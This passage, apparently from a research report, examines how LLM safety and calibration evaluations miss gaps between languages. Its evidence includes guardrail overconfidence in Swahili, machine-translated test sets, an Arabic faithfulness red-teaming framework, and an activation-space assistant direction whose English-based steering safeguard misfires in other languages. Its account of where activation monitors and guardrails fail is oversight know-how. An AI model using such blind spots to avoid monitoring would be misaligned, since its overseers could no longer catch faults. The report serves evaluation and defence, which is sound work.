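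Persian responses also tended to sound less assertive. In English, the models strongly condemned denying girls an education, but in Persian they said girls could benefit from education and disagreed only mildly with the user. This resembles the differences in hedging between languages that Rathi and colleagues found. The joint test didn't compare a response's tone with its accuracy, so it can't show whether the milder wording was better calibrated.

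One of the models answered 35% of the Persian prompts in English. Its Persian score therefore partly measures how safely it writes in English, and overstates how well it would have served a reader who needed a Persian answer. One person reviewed all the Persian responses, and the prompts were in formal Persian, which differs considerably from the language people use in chat.

### English rankings and guardrails

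The best model in English may not be the best in other languages, which matters to a developer who can't test them all. Du and colleagues chose their 25 decision models from a leaderboard whose public tests are all in English. A model's position on the leaderboard had a rank correlation of 0.67 with its accuracy over the 14 languages in their study. Jeffan-31B-1710, in 17th place on the leaderboard, was the most accurate, while GLiDE-27B fell from second to 13th.

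Language only partly explains the difference in rankings. Du and colleagues used a different mix of tasks from the leaderboard, and all 25 models had an English accuracy between 87.1% and 91.4%, so a small difference could move a model by several places. With a correlation of 0.67, the ranking is still useful for excluding weak models, but not for choosing between two good ones for use in Arabic.

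Safety tasks had some of the largest losses. Decision models can act as guardrails, which block a request or text if the probability that it is harmful is high enough. In Swahili, accuracy on these tasks was about 15 points lower than in English, but confidence was only about 3 points lower, so overconfidence grew by 11.6 points. The average increase over the 13 other languages was 3 points. A guardrail that passed its English tests could make far more mistakes in Swahili while its probabilities looked almost normal.

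Much of the Swahili loss came from judging whether text was toxic, where accuracy fell by 37 points. In Tamil, accuracy on safety tasks fell by only 5 points, even though Tamil had the largest overall loss of any language. This difference may not be real, because people translated the Swahili toxicity items and a language model translated the Tamil ones.

An evaluation that records confidence can still miss a difference between languages if it pools all the items in each language, because overconfidence on one task can offset underconfidence on another. The previous section reported a pooled result in which English had a higher ECE than the other languages for these models. When Du and colleagues instead averaged the ECE of 17 separate kinds of task, English had a lower ECE (7.2%) than Swahili and Tamil (both 9.5%) and Thai (9.8%). The two calculations cover somewhat different items, so pooling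 may not explain the whole reversal.

### Who translates the test

Translating an English test with a language model is cheap, but it can make a multilingual gap look smaller. Du and colleagues gave their models the same questions in English, in the benchmark's human translation and in a language model's translation. This comparison was possible on two benchmarks, the reading test Belebele and XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

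| Benchmark | English | Human translation | Model translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8 | 94.1 | 97.7 |
| XNLI | 91.2 | 81.2 | 87.1 |

On Belebele, accuracy was 4.7 points lower than in English with human translations and 1.1 points lower with the model's. On XNLI, the gaps were 10.0 and 4.1 points. Accuracy was higher with the model's translation in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. The effect was largest where models did worst. In Tamil, for example, the gap on Belebele fell from 15.3 points to 6.2. Overconfidence fell too, so a test translated this way would also understate miscalibration.

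Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translations are easier for other models because they stay closer to the English wording. Human translations could also be harder because some contain mistakes, in which case part of the larger gap would come from errors in the test. But people who write to a chatbot in Hebrew or Arabic don't start from an English sentence, so the human translations are probably a better guide to their experience.

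Across the whole study, which mixes tasks and languages, the loss averaged 4.1 points on human translations, 0.6 on translations by the researchers' language model, and 5.3 on items that the benchmarks' creators had translated by machine. Machine translation can therefore distort a result in either direction, perhaps because older systems introduced errors of their own. In Arabic, the average loss rises from 4.1 to 5.6 points when only human-translated items are counted.

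### Faithfulness to a text in Arabic

Honesty tests also check whether a model sticks to what a document says. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) had one model write misleading questions about a passage and another answer them from the passage. Three more models voted on whether each answer was faithful to the passage. The tested models were consistently less faithful in Arabic than in English, both when answering questions and when writing summaries. Simple limits on the output, such as a maximum length, reduced unfaithfulness by up to 30% without retraining.

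This is evidence of worse performance in Arabic, where the system cards mostly leave honesty untested. It doesn't establish worse calibration, because Alotaibi and colleagues didn't record how confident the models were. A model that gave its unfaithful Arabic answers with low confidence could still be well calibrated.

The measured Arabic gap also depends on the judges, since no people labelled the answers. Alotaibi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss subtle departures from a text, particularly across languages. The true gap would be larger than measured if their judges missed more of these in Arabic, as the judge in the joint test did in Persian, and smaller if they wrongly rejected more Arabic answers.

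### The assistant direction inside a model

Some safety methods monitor a model's internal activations instead of its answers. Researchers usually develop these methods in English and assume they work in other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) examined this assumption in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, focusing on the difference between how a model behaves as an ordinary assistant and how it behaves when playing a character.

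They asked Qwen3 32B 50 questions, first with no instructions and then while it played each of 30 roles, such as a doctor, a soldier or an alien. The assistant direction is the difference between the average activations in the two conditions:

$$\mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{default}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{roles}}$$

They computed the direction separately in 31 languages, including Arabic, Persian and Urdu but not Hebrew. Cosine similarity with the English direction (1 if the two are the same, 0 if they are at right angles) ranged from 0.378 in Swahili to 0.911 in Spanish, with an average of 0.743.

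Random variation explains little of this. Two separate runs had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If the true directions in the two languages were identical, this amount of noise would still allow a similarity of about

$$\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886} \approx 0.93$$

which is far above the actual 0.378. Similarity was higher in languages with more pages on the web, with a rank correlation of 0.774. It averaged 0.846 in the best-resourced languages, 0.777 in the middle group, which includes Arabic and Persian, and 0.577 in the lowest group, which includes Urdu.

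Tokenization could produce the same pattern, because averaging activations over many small fragments might by itself change the direction. Yoo and colleagues measured tokens per character rather than per word, because Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese don't separate words with spaces. Languages with more tokens per character were less similar to English, and this correlation (−0.875) was stronger than the one for share of web pages. In a regression with both factors, each was still significantly associated with similarity, with coefficients of 0.485 for share of web pages and −0.429 for tokens per character. Tokenization therefore seems to explain only part of the difference in direction. The length of the direction, which measures how far apart the assistant and the roles are, depended on the share of web pages but not significantly on tokenization.

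Tokens per character may exaggerate the role of tokenization, because a Chinese character carries much more meaning than a letter and so tends to take more tokens. Chinese also had an unusually low similarity (0.62) for a language with so much text, so it alone could have strengthened the apparent link with tokenization. Yoo and colleagues repeated the analysis without Chinese, using tokens per word in the 26 languages that put spaces between words, and the share of web pages remained a strong predictor.

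These differences could affect a safeguard that earlier researchers proposed, in which software adjusts the model's activations whenever they fall too far from the assistant side. With a threshold based on English, the model's average activations in ordinary use were above it in English but below it in all 30 other languages. The software would therefore interfere with normal replies in Arabic but not in English, and a test in English wouldn't reveal this.

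The study doesn't measure honesty or confidence, so a different assistant direction in Arabic doesn't mean that the model is less honest there. The researchers also had one language model translate their prompts, without a human check, and another judge whether the model was playing its role. Still, the result is a reason to test activation-based monitors in each language. The French confidence probe described earlier lost much of its accuracy in Japanese, so the problem can affect measures of confidence too.

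### How much a missed gap would matter

The differences may be too small to matter in the strongest models. Fable 5.1 averages 94.0% accuracy across the 42 languages of GlobalMMLU, so its average overconfidence on that test can't exceed 6 points. Du and colleagues found that on reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points outside English, so calibration barely changed. They also found that Jeffan-31B-1710's overconfidence was on average only 0.1 points higher outside English, which shows that a large gap isn't inevitable. In their training experiments, fine-tuning improved calibration more readily than accuracy.

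More multilingual training may also help, though between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 the gap shrank in ECE but not in AUROC. Reporting only ECE would have overstated the progress.

Small gaps still matter to a system that accepts or rejects answers at a fixed threshold, as the previous section showed for Arabic, and only a large test can detect them. Overconfidence is the average of $p_i - y_i$, so its sampling error depends on the Brier score (BS). For two languages with $N$ questions each and similar Brier scores, the 95% margin of error for the difference in overconfidence is roughly

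$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\,\text{BS}}{N}}$$

The joint test had about 250 questions in Persian. With a Brier score of 0.11, about what a constant, well-calibrated confidence would give at 87% accuracy, 250 questions leave a margin of error of almost 6 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points, slightly less than the 2.3-point increase that Du and colleagues found in Arabic, would take about 2,000 questions. Parallel questions would reduce that number somewhat, because the same questions tend to be difficult in both languages.

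Letter tasks probably matter less for safety than facts, medical advice or harmful requests, so a developer with a limited budget for testing in Hebrew would learn more about the risks to users by testing those. But exact characters matter when a model copies a name or a passport number into a form, or hides the digits of an account number. A person might notice a mistake in a short reply, while a program that processes thousands of forms would have to rely on a check or on the model's confidence. No published study seems to have measured that confidence for such tasks in Hebrew or Arabic.
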